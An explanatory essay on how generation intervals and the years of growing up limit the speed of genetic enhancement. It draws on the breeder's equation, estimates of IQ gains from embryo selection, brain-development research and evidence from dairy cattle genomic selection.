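# How Growing Up and Generation Length Limit the Speed of Biological Enhancement

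## The three waits: having children, raising them and learning what worked

Genetic enhancement is the use of genetic technology to give future people better health or more of some ability than they would otherwise have had. The technologies that would let parents do this are called reprogenetics, and they work by selection or editing. In selection, a clinic makes several embryos and the parents choose one. In editing, a laboratory changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that will form it. Both intervene at the start of a life, and the results appear over the following decades.

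Discussions of enhancement often use "compounding" for three processes that move at different speeds. Genetic gains can accumulate from one generation to the next, as they do in farm animals, which requires only reproduction. Enhanced people can invent better methods of enhancement for their successors, which is self-reinforcing improvement, but they must first grow up and get an education. Researchers can learn whether an intervention did what they hoped and correct the next version, but they have nothing to measure until somebody has grown up.

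### Genes, scores and embryos

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a working part of the cell, usually a protein. People's DNA differs in millions of places, and geneticists call these differences variants. Some diseases result from a single variant. Height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, as well as on upbringing, illness and luck.

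Heritability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* (Berry, Bermingham and colleagues, 2011) uses the narrow form, which counts only the additive effects that parents pass on to their offspring. Heritability describes a population under particular conditions, so a value of 0.5 for height does not mean that half of any one person's height came from genes.

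A polygenic score predicts an individual's trait or disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. *PEStimate*, a paper on predicting disease risk after embryo screening, describes a polygenic score for disease as a weighted count of the risk-raising variants a person carries. The weights come from studies that compare the genomes and traits of very large numbers of people.

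Embryo selection applies such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in the laboratory and read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo (five to ten, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*). The clinic transfers the embryo with the best score first and, if it fails to implant, the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, puts the typical number of embryos at around five, which is one reason the gain from a single round is small. Companies already sell the service for both disease risk and traits such as height. It is not standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists several professional societies that have warned against offering it yet.

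### How gain accumulates: the breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders have a formula for how fast selection changes a population. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, credit its core to the animal breeder Jay Lush, and credit Eberhart with dividing the result by the length of the cycle so that it gives gain per year:

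R = i × r × σ / L

- R is the genetic gain per year, in whatever units the trait has.
- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen candidates stand above the average candidate on the score used for choosing, in standard deviations. Taking the best of ten gives an i of about 1.5.
- r is the selection accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true genetic value among the candidates. A perfect predictor has an r of 1.
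- σ is the genetic standard deviation, a measure of how much the candidates really differ in their genes for the trait.
- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

Suppose, for illustration, that i is 1.5, r is 0.4 and σ is one unit. Each round then yields 0.6 units. With a human L of 27 years, that is about 0.02 units a year. Irish cattle have an L of about six years, according to Berry and colleagues, so the same selection would yield 0.1 units a year. A laboratory that completed a round every six months would gain 1.2 units a year.

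Shortening the generation length, L, is an unusually good way to speed up gain, because gain per year is inversely proportional to L. Raising selection intensity, i, is much less efficient. Going from the best of ten to the best of a hundred takes ten times as many candidates and raises i only from about 1.5 to 2.5. Accuracy cannot exceed 1. Cobb and colleagues similarly judged shorter breeding cycles the most promising way to speed up gain in crops without a much larger programme.

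Berry and colleagues call genetic gain "cumulative and permanent", since the genes persist in the population and the next round of selection starts from a higher base. A person with a selected genome who has children with an unselected partner passes on half of the advantage on average, so human gains would accumulate at the rate the equation gives only if partners came from selected families too. Breeders can arrange this because they decide who mates with whom, but nobody does that for humans.

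### Five rounds of selection, timed

The equation gives a yearly rate, but producing skilled adults adds one more wait at the end, the maturation time (M), which is the number of years from birth until a person can do skilled independent work. A worked example combining the two waits assumes an L of 27 years, an M of 25 years and five rounds of selection, and ignores the months of pregnancy.

Take first the slow way, with one round per human generation. Parents choose an embryo, the child grows up and at 27 chooses among embryos in turn. The fifth round happens four generations after the first, so the last children are born in year 108. They reach skilled adulthood 25 years later:

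4 × 27 + 25 = 133 years.

The fast way is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to run several selection cycles on laboratory embryos before any child is born. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and choose again. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Carl Shulman first described the technique in its current form in 2009, and its attraction is that it packs several generations of selection into a fraction of one human maturation period. If each cycle takes half a year, which is again an assumption, then:

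5 × 0.5 + 25 = 27.5 years.

The breeding part shrinks from 108 years to two and a half, a factor of 43. The whole wait shrinks by a factor of less than five, because the 25 years of growing up are in both sums. Changing the inputs one at a time makes the same point:

| Five rounds, under these assumptions | Years of breeding | Years of growing up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round per generation, parents aged 27 | 108 | 25 | 133 |
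| One round per generation, parents aged 20 | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| Half-year laboratory cycles | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Two-month laboratory cycles | 0.8 | 25 | 25.8 |
| Half-year laboratory cycles, skilled at 20 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

The two-month figure comes from *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2018), which proposed such a system for cattle and other farm animals, with no live birth needed between rounds. For people, going from six months to two would save less than two years. Once selection has moved into the laboratory, making it even faster gains almost nothing, and any large saving has to come from shortening childhood and schooling.

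### Enhanced people as researchers

Self-reinforcing improvement rests on the idea that abler people do better science, including the science of enhancement. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom state the premise in the abstract of their article on embryo selection, which MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reprinted: human capital is "a major input to scientific progress." (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit where Shulman had been a research fellow.)

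If an enhanced person needs 25 years to grow up and then 10 years of research to produce a better method, each loop takes 35 years. The first enhanced children, born in year 0, would deliver their improved method in year 35. Children born with the help of that method would deliver the next one in year 70. The third group would finish in year 105, so a century holds two complete loops. If every loop doubled the power of the method, which is a generous assumption, growth would average about 2 percent a year.

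Laboratory cycles hardly change the number of loops that fit in a century. Adding five half-year rounds to the start of each loop makes every generation of researchers much more enhanced, but it also lengthens the loop to 37.5 years, so only two still fit. Earlier maturity makes more difference: if people became skilled adults at 20 and research still took a decade, three loops would fit. If research also took only five years, four would fit.

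The real process would be less regular. Children are born every year, so after the first 35 years improvements would arrive continuously rather than in steps, though each would still depend on children born about 35 years earlier. Ordinary scientists would also keep improving the methods. The figure of two loops therefore limits only how often enhancement can contribute to its own further progress, not all progress in enhancement.

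Even one loop may be too slow for some purposes, since a child born today will still be at school in 15 years. An online *FAQ* defends work on reprogenetics against the objection that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, will come too soon for the technology to help. But it concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if such AI arrives within 15 years.

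### Finding out whether it worked

The remaining wait is for evidence. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* argues that controlled trials of embryo screening are impossible because the health outcomes would take many decades to appear. A couple who choose an embryo for its low risk of heart disease will learn very little until their child is well into middle age, and even then one healthy adult can't show that the screening worked. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared embryos chosen by breast cancer score with those chosen by the usual quality grading, and found that their score rankings typically differed by only 10 to 12 points. Nobody yet knows whether a difference of that size would change a child's health.

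Some of this evidence already exists from adults. Researchers can test a polygenic score on adult siblings today, without waiting for screened children to grow up. These tests matter because scores work less well within families than in the general population. Knowing how a gene variant causes disease can also substitute for a trial. Nobody has run a trial of screening embryos for harmful BRCA variants either, but clinics in many countries do it because biologists understand how these variants sharply raise the risk of breast cancer.

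Neither shortcut helps much when the intervention produces a genome unlike any that living adults carry, as would happen with an edit that no one has ever had or after many rounds of selection in a dish. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions might become less accurate over several generations of embryos, so they propose raising some animals to adulthood, measuring them and updating the predictor. The wait for this evidence enters the breeder's equation through r, the accuracy of prediction. Cattle breeders can restore a falling r in a few years, but the same correction takes decades in humans.

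In the slow version of the timing example, the people born in round one are 27 years old when round two begins, so everyone can see how they turned out. In the fast version, all five rounds are finished after two and a half years, before any child has been born. The fast version saves 105 years partly by going without the feedback those years would have brought.

### Where the 27 years come from

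The figure for L is well supported, but less precise than its two digits suggest. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated it from mutations. Older parents pass on a different number and mix of new mutations than younger parents do. The team measured this relationship in 1,247 Icelandic families, each with a child and both parents. They then took 25.3 million variants from populations around the world, used another method's estimates of when each arose, and worked out which parental ages best fitted the mix of mutations from each period.

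The generation interval averaged 26.9 years (standard error 3.4), with averages of 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers. It fell from a peak of 29.8 years about 38,000 years ago to a low of 24.9 around 6,400 years ago, and has risen since. Using the low and the peak in the timing example gives 125 and 144 years, instead of 133.

*Limited role of generation time changes* challenges this method. It tested whether shifts in parents' ages alone could explain how the mix of mutations has changed, and concluded that they play a limited part. If other factors also changed the mix, the rises and falls in generation time that Wang and colleagues report are doubtful. The overall level of their estimates also depends on assuming that the ages of the Icelandic parents represent the most recent period. But the average has other support. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan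 Populations* cites generation times of about 32 years for men and 26 for women in present-day hunter-gatherer societies, a little above the genetic estimate.

Twenty-seven years is not a biological minimum for a generation. Puberty starts between 8 and 14, and many people have had children at 20. Most of the historical variation that Wang and colleagues found was in the age of fathers, which they attributed to social causes and men's longer fertility. The estimated age of mothers has risen recently and is now higher than at any other point in the 250,000 years. An enhancement programme that depended on earlier parenthood would have to reverse that trend, and people would have to start families at the age when they are still training.

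### Why growing up takes so long

Human children grow slowly even compared with other apes, and one explanation is that their brains use so much energy. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood, and compared this with how fast the body grows. The brain's share peaks in childhood, at the equivalent of about 66 percent of the body's resting energy use. At birth it is lower, at 52.5 percent in boys and 59.8 percent in girls, even though the brain is then at its largest relative to the body.

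The body grows most slowly at the age when the brain's demand for glucose is highest. Growth slows in proportion as that demand rises after birth, then picks up again as demand declines, until puberty. Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) reports that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's. The brain has nearly finished growing by then, so its size doesn't explain the difference. Simon, in *Inside the very hungry brains of preschoolers*, a Harvard profile of Kuzawa, attributes the high glucose use to the surplus connections between nerve cells that children maintain while they learn quickly.

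The mirrored curves suggest, but do not prove, that long childhoods evolved because of the brain's energy needs. The preprint *Childhood First* argues instead that shared childcare lengthened childhood first and large brains followed. Fossils of several early human relatives with chimpanzee-sized brains, including *Homo naledi*, show prolonged development, and Neanderthals' teeth developed faster than ours although their brains were at least comparable in size. Neither account offers a way to make a child grow up faster. If the energy account is right, faster body growth would compete for energy with the learning that childhood is for.

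The brain also keeps changing long after the body stops growing. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, used 4,216 scans of people from birth to 90 to trace the wiring between brain regions. They found that the pattern of change shifts direction at around 9, 32, 66 and 83. Between 9 and 32 the network becomes more efficient, meaning that signals need fewer steps to get from one region to another, and this efficiency peaks at about 29. The team calls this whole phase adolescence. An earlier study, *A genomic lifespan program that reorganises the young adult brain*, found a comparable shift in gene activity in the prefrontal cortex, centred on age 26 in men and 27.5 in women.

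Surgeons, engineers and mathematicians do skilled work in their twenties, while their brains are still in this phase, so 32 should not be read as the age at which people become competent. The study measured wiring, not the ability to do a job. Its main analysis compares scans of different people at different ages, mostly in Britain and the United States, rather than following anyone over time, and the exact turning points shift somewhat with the curve the researchers fit. Biology prevents anyone from being a skilled adult at five, but it sets no clear threshold between the late teens and the early thirties, and the 25 years in the timing example are mostly an assumption about schooling.

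## Embryo selection once per human generation

When parents choose among their embryos, the next round of selection has to wait for those children to grow up. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the first detailed estimates of how much one round could raise intelligence, measured in IQ points. IQ is scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

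| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | less than 130 |

The last two rows give loose upper limits. Five rounds at 11.5 points each total only 57.5, and Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns to reduce the real total further. The table also doesn't show how long the gains would take. At 27 years a generation, the people in the five-generation row would become skilled adults in year 133, and those in the ten-generation row in year 268.

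### The assumption of near-perfect prediction

All the single-round figures assume a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos. This is optimistic, because a clinic can select only on the differences it can read in the embryos' DNA. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls 7.5 conservative because it puts the standard deviation among real siblings at 7 to 11 points. That is fair as a description of how much siblings differ, but some of those differences can't be read in DNA.

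*SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that common genetic variants explain about half of the variance in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Full siblings have about half as much genetic variance among them as unrelated people do, so the variance from these variants among siblings is about a quarter of the total. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the corresponding standard deviation is about half of the population's 15 IQ points, or 7.5 points. A polygenic score could reveal that whole spread only if it captured the effect of every variant without error.

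No predictor in 2014 came close to this accuracy. *SRG 4* estimates that the best one explained about 2 percent of the variance in IQ. By the same arithmetic, the visible spread among embryos was 1.5 points, and choosing the best of ten would have gained 2.3 points instead of 11.5.

### Why extra embryos add so little

In the table, the first ten embryos bring 11.5 points, the next 90 bring 7.3 and the next 900 only 5.5. The gains shrink because the scores follow a bell curve, with most embryos near the parents' average and very high scores rare. The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far. The 101st has a 1 in 101 chance, and if it is the best, it usually beats the previous best by a smaller margin. For large numbers of embryos, the total gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number.

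Doubling the share of variance the score explains raises the gain more than doubling the number of embryos. Selection accuracy, r, is the square root of that share, so doubling the share raises the gain by 41 percent. Going from ten embryos to twenty raises it by 21 percent. But having few embryos limits the gain from better accuracy. A couple with three embryos would gain only 6.3 points on average even if the score had no error, because the best of three is rarely far above the average.

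### What Shulman and Bostrom expected, and when

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts over the next 50 years", with large effects accumulating only over several generations. They thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could change this by making iterated embryo selection possible.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that enhanced children would need at least twenty years to become fully productive, and longer still to make up a substantial part of the labour force. He also expects few parents to use the technology at first. He therefore treats enhanced voters, inventors and scientists as a factor mainly in scenarios that run well into the second half of this century.

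A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion proposed investigating how far money could speed this up, because very able people might solve problems that threaten humanity's survival. The participant added the condition "assuming we last long enough for them to mature, of course". Funding can bring forward the birth of the first selected children, but it does little to shorten the twenty years they then take to grow up.

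### What scores have delivered since

In the first careful test against real scores, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated that screening with the polygenic scores then available would gain only about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 centimetres of height. The study also used large families with grown children as stand-ins for batches of embryos, and checked whether the child with the highest score for height was the tallest. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that this was true in seven of 28 families, and that in five the child with the highest score was shorter than the family average.

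Scores have improved a good deal since then. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post surveying the companies, puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. It also explains why scores can predict less accurately within families. In the general population, they may pick up family wealth or ethnic background along with genes, and these don't differ between embryos from the same couple.

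Herasight's researchers tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among unrelated people, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a test result 0.41 standard deviations higher. Between siblings the figure was 0.36, nearly 90 percent as large. A smaller sample of American children aged 9 and 10 gave almost the same result. The British test had only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. After correcting for such noise in both samples, the researchers estimated a combined association of 0.45 between the score and underlying ability.

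Under random mating, the standard deviation of scores among a couple's embryos is about 0.71 times that in the population. Multiplying that by the figure of 0.45 and by the 15-point standard deviation of IQ gives a predictable spread among embryos of about 4.8 IQ points, compared with the 7.5 that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The expected gain would then be 5.5 points from selecting the best of five embryos and 7.3 from selecting the best of ten. Without the correction for noisy testing, the gains would be 4.4 and 5.8 points.

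One objection to these figures is that Herasight, for commercial reasons, kept secret how it built its score. One of the three reviewers of its paper strongly recommended rejecting it unless the company disclosed the details. The editor accepted the paper but acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the score's reported accuracy. The company answers that it described its validation methods in full and that a score built from public data supported the same main conclusions. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the headline number still rests on the company's own test. The company could settle the matter without revealing how the score was built by letting outsiders apply it to siblings whose data the company has never seen.

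According to Live Science (2026), the field has no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and companies that advertise misleadingly face few consequences.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, simulated 100,000 families with a deliberately optimistic predictor and found that choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by at most 6 points. The essay calls this small because one person's results on two sittings of an IQ test typically differ by about 8 points. That comparison is fair for a single family, since the parents could never tell whether selection had worked. It is less relevant to a population, because random testing errors average out over thousands of children while a real gain of 6 points does not. The company's range also includes 6 points, so the two sides disagree more about whether such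 a gain matters than about its size.

All these figures are for couples who have several healthy embryos and select for a single trait. Real patients lose some embryos in storage and others to failed implantation or miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. With 2016 polygenic scores, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points without these losses, but the expected gains for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

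The scores also work less well for people of other ancestries, because researchers built them mostly from the DNA of people of European descent. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept about 66 percent of its effect among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, although the sample included only 136 East Asian Americans. Parents also want things besides intelligence. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents do not just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. They may prefer an embryo with a lower risk of disease to one with two extra IQ points.

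### From gain per generation to gain per year

Dividing the gain per generation by a generation interval of 27 years gives the annual rate. The table below applies Shulman and Bostrom's ideal spread of 7.5 points and the current spread of 4.8 to the same numbers of embryos, and does not account for losses during IVF.

| Embryos to choose from | Ideal score: points per generation | Ideal score: points per year | Current score: points per generation | Current score: points per year |
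|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.32 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 0.43 | 7.3 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 0.70 | 11.9 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 0.90 | 15.4 | 0.57 |

For comparison, *SRG 4* puts the rise in measured IQ over much of the twentieth century at about 3 points per decade, or 0.3 a year, without embryo selection. Researchers still argue over how much of the rise reflects real ability and over its causes, which may include better nutrition, less lead in the environment and smaller families. The trend may also be ending. A society in which every couple chose among five embryos using today's best score would gain about two-thirds as much per year as test scores rose during that period.

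Even a gain of 0.2 points a year requires every couple in every generation to take part. If one couple in ten took part, the average gain across the population would be about 0.02 points a year. Perfecting the score would raise the annual gain by less than 60 percent, however many embryos were created. Going much faster than that would require creating far more embryos or shortening the generation interval.

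### How fast selected people would fill the workforce

Enhancing newborns takes a long time to change the workforce. Suppose every child born from year 0 onwards is enhanced, the same number of people are born each year, and everyone works from 20 to 65. For the first 20 years, the workforce contains no enhanced people. After that, an enhanced age group replaces one of the workforce's 45 unenhanced age groups each year, so the enhanced share in year t is (t − 20) / 45 until it reaches 100 percent. The table also covers two slower cases, one in which 10 percent of newborns are enhanced every year and one in which the share of newborns enhanced rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over 30 years.

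| Year | All births from year 0 | 10% of births | Rising to all births over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 22% | 2% | 4% |
| 42 | 49% | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 67% | 7% | 33% |
| 65 | 100% | 10% | 67% |
| 95 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Most of this delay comes from the length of careers. If people started work at 16 and still retired at 65, enhanced workers would make up half the workforce only two years sooner. Faster schooling lets the first enhanced people start work earlier, but it does little to make everyone else retire sooner.

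With a gain of 5.5 points per round, the average worker in the first column would be 2.7 points above the old average in year 42. Children of the second round would start work in year 47 and make up 40 percent of the workforce by year 65, when the overall average would be 7.7 points above the old one. With 10 percent uptake, the gain in year 42 would be about a quarter of a point, far too small to notice.

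Even 10 percent may be generous. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that use in the United States is unlikely ever to exceed about that level, because selection requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant and which only about 1 percent of American parents had used as of 2016. In 2004, only 28 percent of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, but attitudes might change faster than medicine. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then came to accept it.

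But averages understate what a minority could contribute to research, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a group's average rose by 5.5 points and its spread stayed the same, about 1 in 240 would. If 10 percent of the workforce had this advantage and were otherwise typical, they would make up about a quarter of all workers above 145. With the ideal gain of 11.5 points, they would make up half. Self-reinforcing improvement could therefore begin well before enhanced people were common. But at 10 percent uptake, enhanced people would not make up 10 percent of the workforce until year 65. In year 30, they would make up about 7 percent of workers above 145 at the current gain of 5.5 points.

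### Waiting for a better method

Parents who expect the technology to improve have a reason to put off having children. If a couple could gain 5.5 points today by choosing among five embryos, and better scores added half a point to that gain every year, waiting four years would give their child two more points. If every couple waited four years, the first enhanced generation would be born four years later, and every date in the workforce table would move four years later too. If each later generation also waited, the generation interval would rise from 27 to 31 years, and each round of selection would have to produce a 15 percent larger gain to keep the annual rate the same.

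The incentive to wait weakens as the score approaches its limit. With five embryos, the ideal gain is 8.7 points, only 3.2 more than today's. If the gain rose by half a point a year, it would reach that limit in under seven years, and couples would then gain nothing more by waiting. Improvement would probably slow before then, because the variants that remain to be found have the smallest effects, so each further year of waiting would add less than the one before.

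Waiting also leaves a woman with fewer eggs. If a delay cut the number of usable embryos from ten to five, the score would have to become 32 percent more accurate to compensate, which means explaining 75 percent more of the variance. Freezing eggs or embryos early avoids most of that loss and lets parents use a better score later. But it doesn't shorten the generation interval, because the child is still born later.

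Making eggs from stem cells would revive the incentive to wait. If laboratories could offer a couple a hundred embryos instead of five, today's score would yield 11.9 points rather than 5.5. That extra 6.4 points is twice what the couple could gain by waiting for a perfect score, so a credible promise of such eggs within a few years could delay more births than steady progress in prediction would.

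## Dairy cattle: what happened when breeders cut the generation interval

Cattle breeders have already cut the generation interval on a national scale. Around 2009, breeders in the United States, Canada and France began choosing bulls by their DNA instead of waiting to see how much milk the bulls' daughters gave. Within a few years, the fathers of new breeding bulls were less than half as old as before. These countries had decades of records on millions of animals, so geneticists could measure how the change affected yearly genetic gain and genetic diversity.

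### Waiting for the daughters

A bull gives no milk, so the best evidence about his genes for milk used to come from his daughters' production, a method called progeny testing. *Generation intervals in the age of genomics*, a Hoard's Dairyman article by a Penn State University dairy geneticist, sets out the timeline. A bull takes about a year to reach sexual maturity. Distributing his semen to test herds and waiting for his daughters to be born takes another year. The daughters need two years to grow up, calve and start giving milk, and one more year to produce enough for a reliable estimate. The bull is then five years old, and his sons are born about a year later.

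Judging bulls by their daughters' records was accurate. In *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*, Lee, Dang and colleagues (2019) studied Korean cattle of the Holstein breed, which dominates milk production in many countries. For milk yield in a cow's first lactation, they put selection accuracy at 0.87 for bulls with daughters' records, compared with 0.47 using pedigree alone. Pedigree is less accurate partly because full brothers have the same ancestors and so get the same estimate, even though each inherits a different half of their parents' genes.

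### Scoring bulls from DNA

Genomic selection uses the cattle version of a polygenic score. Statisticians estimate the effects of tens of thousands of variants from a reference population, a large group of animals with both DNA and performance records. Breeders can then score a calf at birth, or as an embryo, and use it as a parent soon after puberty. The first official US scores came out in January 2009.

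Females became parents earlier too. According to eXtension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection*, a guide for farmers, breeders routinely collect eggs from the best heifers at six to eight months old, fertilise them in the laboratory and transfer the embryos. Cheap DNA tests also let breeding companies screen tens of thousands of bulls instead of a few thousand. Genomic selection therefore increased selection intensity as well as shortening the generation interval, which makes it harder to tell how much of the extra gain came from shorter generations.

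### What American Holsteins gained

García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, used the US national dairy database to measure the effect on milk, fat and protein yields, productive lifespan, fertility and somatic cell score, which indicates udder infection. They divided parents into fathers of bulls, fathers of cows, mothers of bulls and mothers of cows. For each group they calculated the parents' average age and their selection differential, meaning how far the chosen parents were above the average animal. The gain per year is the sum of the four differentials divided by the sum of the four ages.

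The average age of fathers of bulls fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and that of mothers of bulls from about 4 to nearly 2.5. Yearly gains rose by 50 to 100 percent for yield traits and to three or four times their old level for traits of low heritability. The gains in the low-heritability traits started from a low base, because fertility, lifespan and udder health had been improving very little or getting worse. For such traits, one animal's record is a poor guide to its genes, so pooling the records of a large reference population helps a great deal.

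A follow-up study, *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018), separated the speed of selection from its strength. It applied the same method to Net Merit, an index that combines a cow's traits into a dollar value, using data on more than 36 million Holstein cows and 366,000 bulls born since 1975.

| Holstein parents | Average age, 2006–2010 | Average age, 2011–2016 | Selection differential, 2006–2010 | Selection differential, 2011–2016 |
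|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | $370 | $521 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 | 5.3 | $256 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 | 3.0 | $192 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.7 | 3.5 | $27 | $32 |
| Sum | 21.0 | 14.9 | $845 | $1,290 |

Dividing the sums gives a gain of about $40 a year before and $87 after. Younger parents alone would have raised it to $57, and stronger selection alone to $61. Younger parents therefore account for slightly less than half of the improvement. Genomic selection may not account for all of the stronger selection, because the differentials had already risen by 47 percent between 2001–2005 and 2006–2010.

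Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that gain among marketed bulls rose from $40 to $85 a year, which they credit mainly to a halving of the generation interval. Their explanation fits bulls better than cows. Ruiz-López and colleagues' figures for the parents of bulls show intervals shortening by a factor of 1.7 and selection differentials rising by a factor of 1.5. Cows lagged because farmers kept using older bulls to sire them. By 2018, according to eXtension, about 40 percent of the semen sold still came from bulls with daughters' records.

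Guinan (2021) points out in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* that the four-group method assumes a closed population, while ordinary farms buy semen from elite herds elsewhere. The method therefore describes elite breeding herds better than commercial ones. A later analysis instead followed average genetic values over time in 154,000 bulls and 33 million cows. Milk SA's summary of that analysis, *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, reports gains up to 192 percent higher since 2009 in Holsteins and Jerseys, but declining fertility in most of the five breeds studied. The improvement in Holstein fertility was therefore not typical.

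### Three French breeds

In France, the extra gain was smaller than the cut in the interval. In *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) compared progeny-tested bulls born between 2005 and 2010 with bulls born between 2012 and 2015 and marketed under genomic selection. Their data covered 7,017 bulls from two French breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, and the international Holstein. For each breed, they measured how fast the bulls' overall merit score rose from one birth year to the next.

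If gain per generation had stayed the same, halving the interval would have doubled the yearly gain. Dividing the change in yearly gain by the change in speed shows how much gain per generation remained:

| Breed | Old interval | Interval shorter by a factor of | Yearly gain higher by | Implied gain per generation, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 5.8 years | 1.7 | 50% | 88% |
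| Normande | 5.8 years | 1.9 | 71% | 90% |
| Holstein | 4.9 years | 2.0 | 33% | 67% |

In Holsteins, the improvement per generation fell to about two-thirds of its earlier level (1.33 / 2), but twice as many generations fit into the same time.

These figures probably overstate the loss, because the interval factors are for bulls born in 2015, when parents were youngest, while the yearly gains cover births from 2012 to 2015. Dividing the paper's rate of pedigree inbreeding per generation by its yearly rate gives average intervals of about 3.8, 3.7 and 2.9 years over the whole genomic period. With those intervals, gain per generation was about 98 percent of its old level in Montbéliarde, 110 percent in Normande and 78 percent in Holsteins. The gains are also uncertain because they are based on only four birth years. For Montbéliarde, the standard error is so large that the true rise in yearly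 gain could be anywhere from under 10 to over 90 percent.

Only the Holstein loss is clear, and lower accuracy may not be the cause. Doublet and colleagues suggest that the breeds differ because their merit formulas and breeding goals differ. The American data also show that gain per generation can rise while the interval falls if breeders select more strongly.

### Why a faster cycle can be less accurate

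In Lee and colleagues' Korean data, selection accuracy was 0.62 for young bulls scored from DNA and 0.87 for bulls with daughters' records. Using young bulls would therefore reduce the gain that bulls contribute per generation by 29 percent. Fathers in that population averaged 8.1 years old, so by the breeder's equation, younger bulls would contribute more gain per year as long as their average age was below 5.8. At 2.5 years, they would contribute 2.3 times as much per year, even with the lower accuracy.

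A bull's score is less accurate when he is young because the evidence comes from more distant relatives. If breeders replace the parents before anyone has measured them or their offspring, the newest records come from earlier generations. The scores also become less accurate as generations pass. Most of the variants on a DNA chip have no effect themselves but lie close to variants that do. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its chromosomes exchange segments, which can separate a variant on the chip from the nearby one that has the effect. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that breeders need new performance records to re-estimate the chip variants' effects and keep the scores accurate.

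A simulation of laying hens shows more directly than the cattle data how a shorter generation interval reduces gain per generation, because it kept the number of selected parents the same in each generation. In *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens*, Doublet, Lecerf and colleagues (2026) started from the real DNA of nearly 1,900 birds and simulated 600 weeks of selection on egg weight, shell strength and laying rate, repeating each programme 30 times. When DNA from both sexes was used, halving the interval from 60 weeks to 30 reduced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.62. Yearly gain rose by 43 percent instead of doubling, so gain per generation fell to about 71 percent of its old level. Part of the loss arose because the faster programme measured 2,000 hens per generation instead of 3,000.

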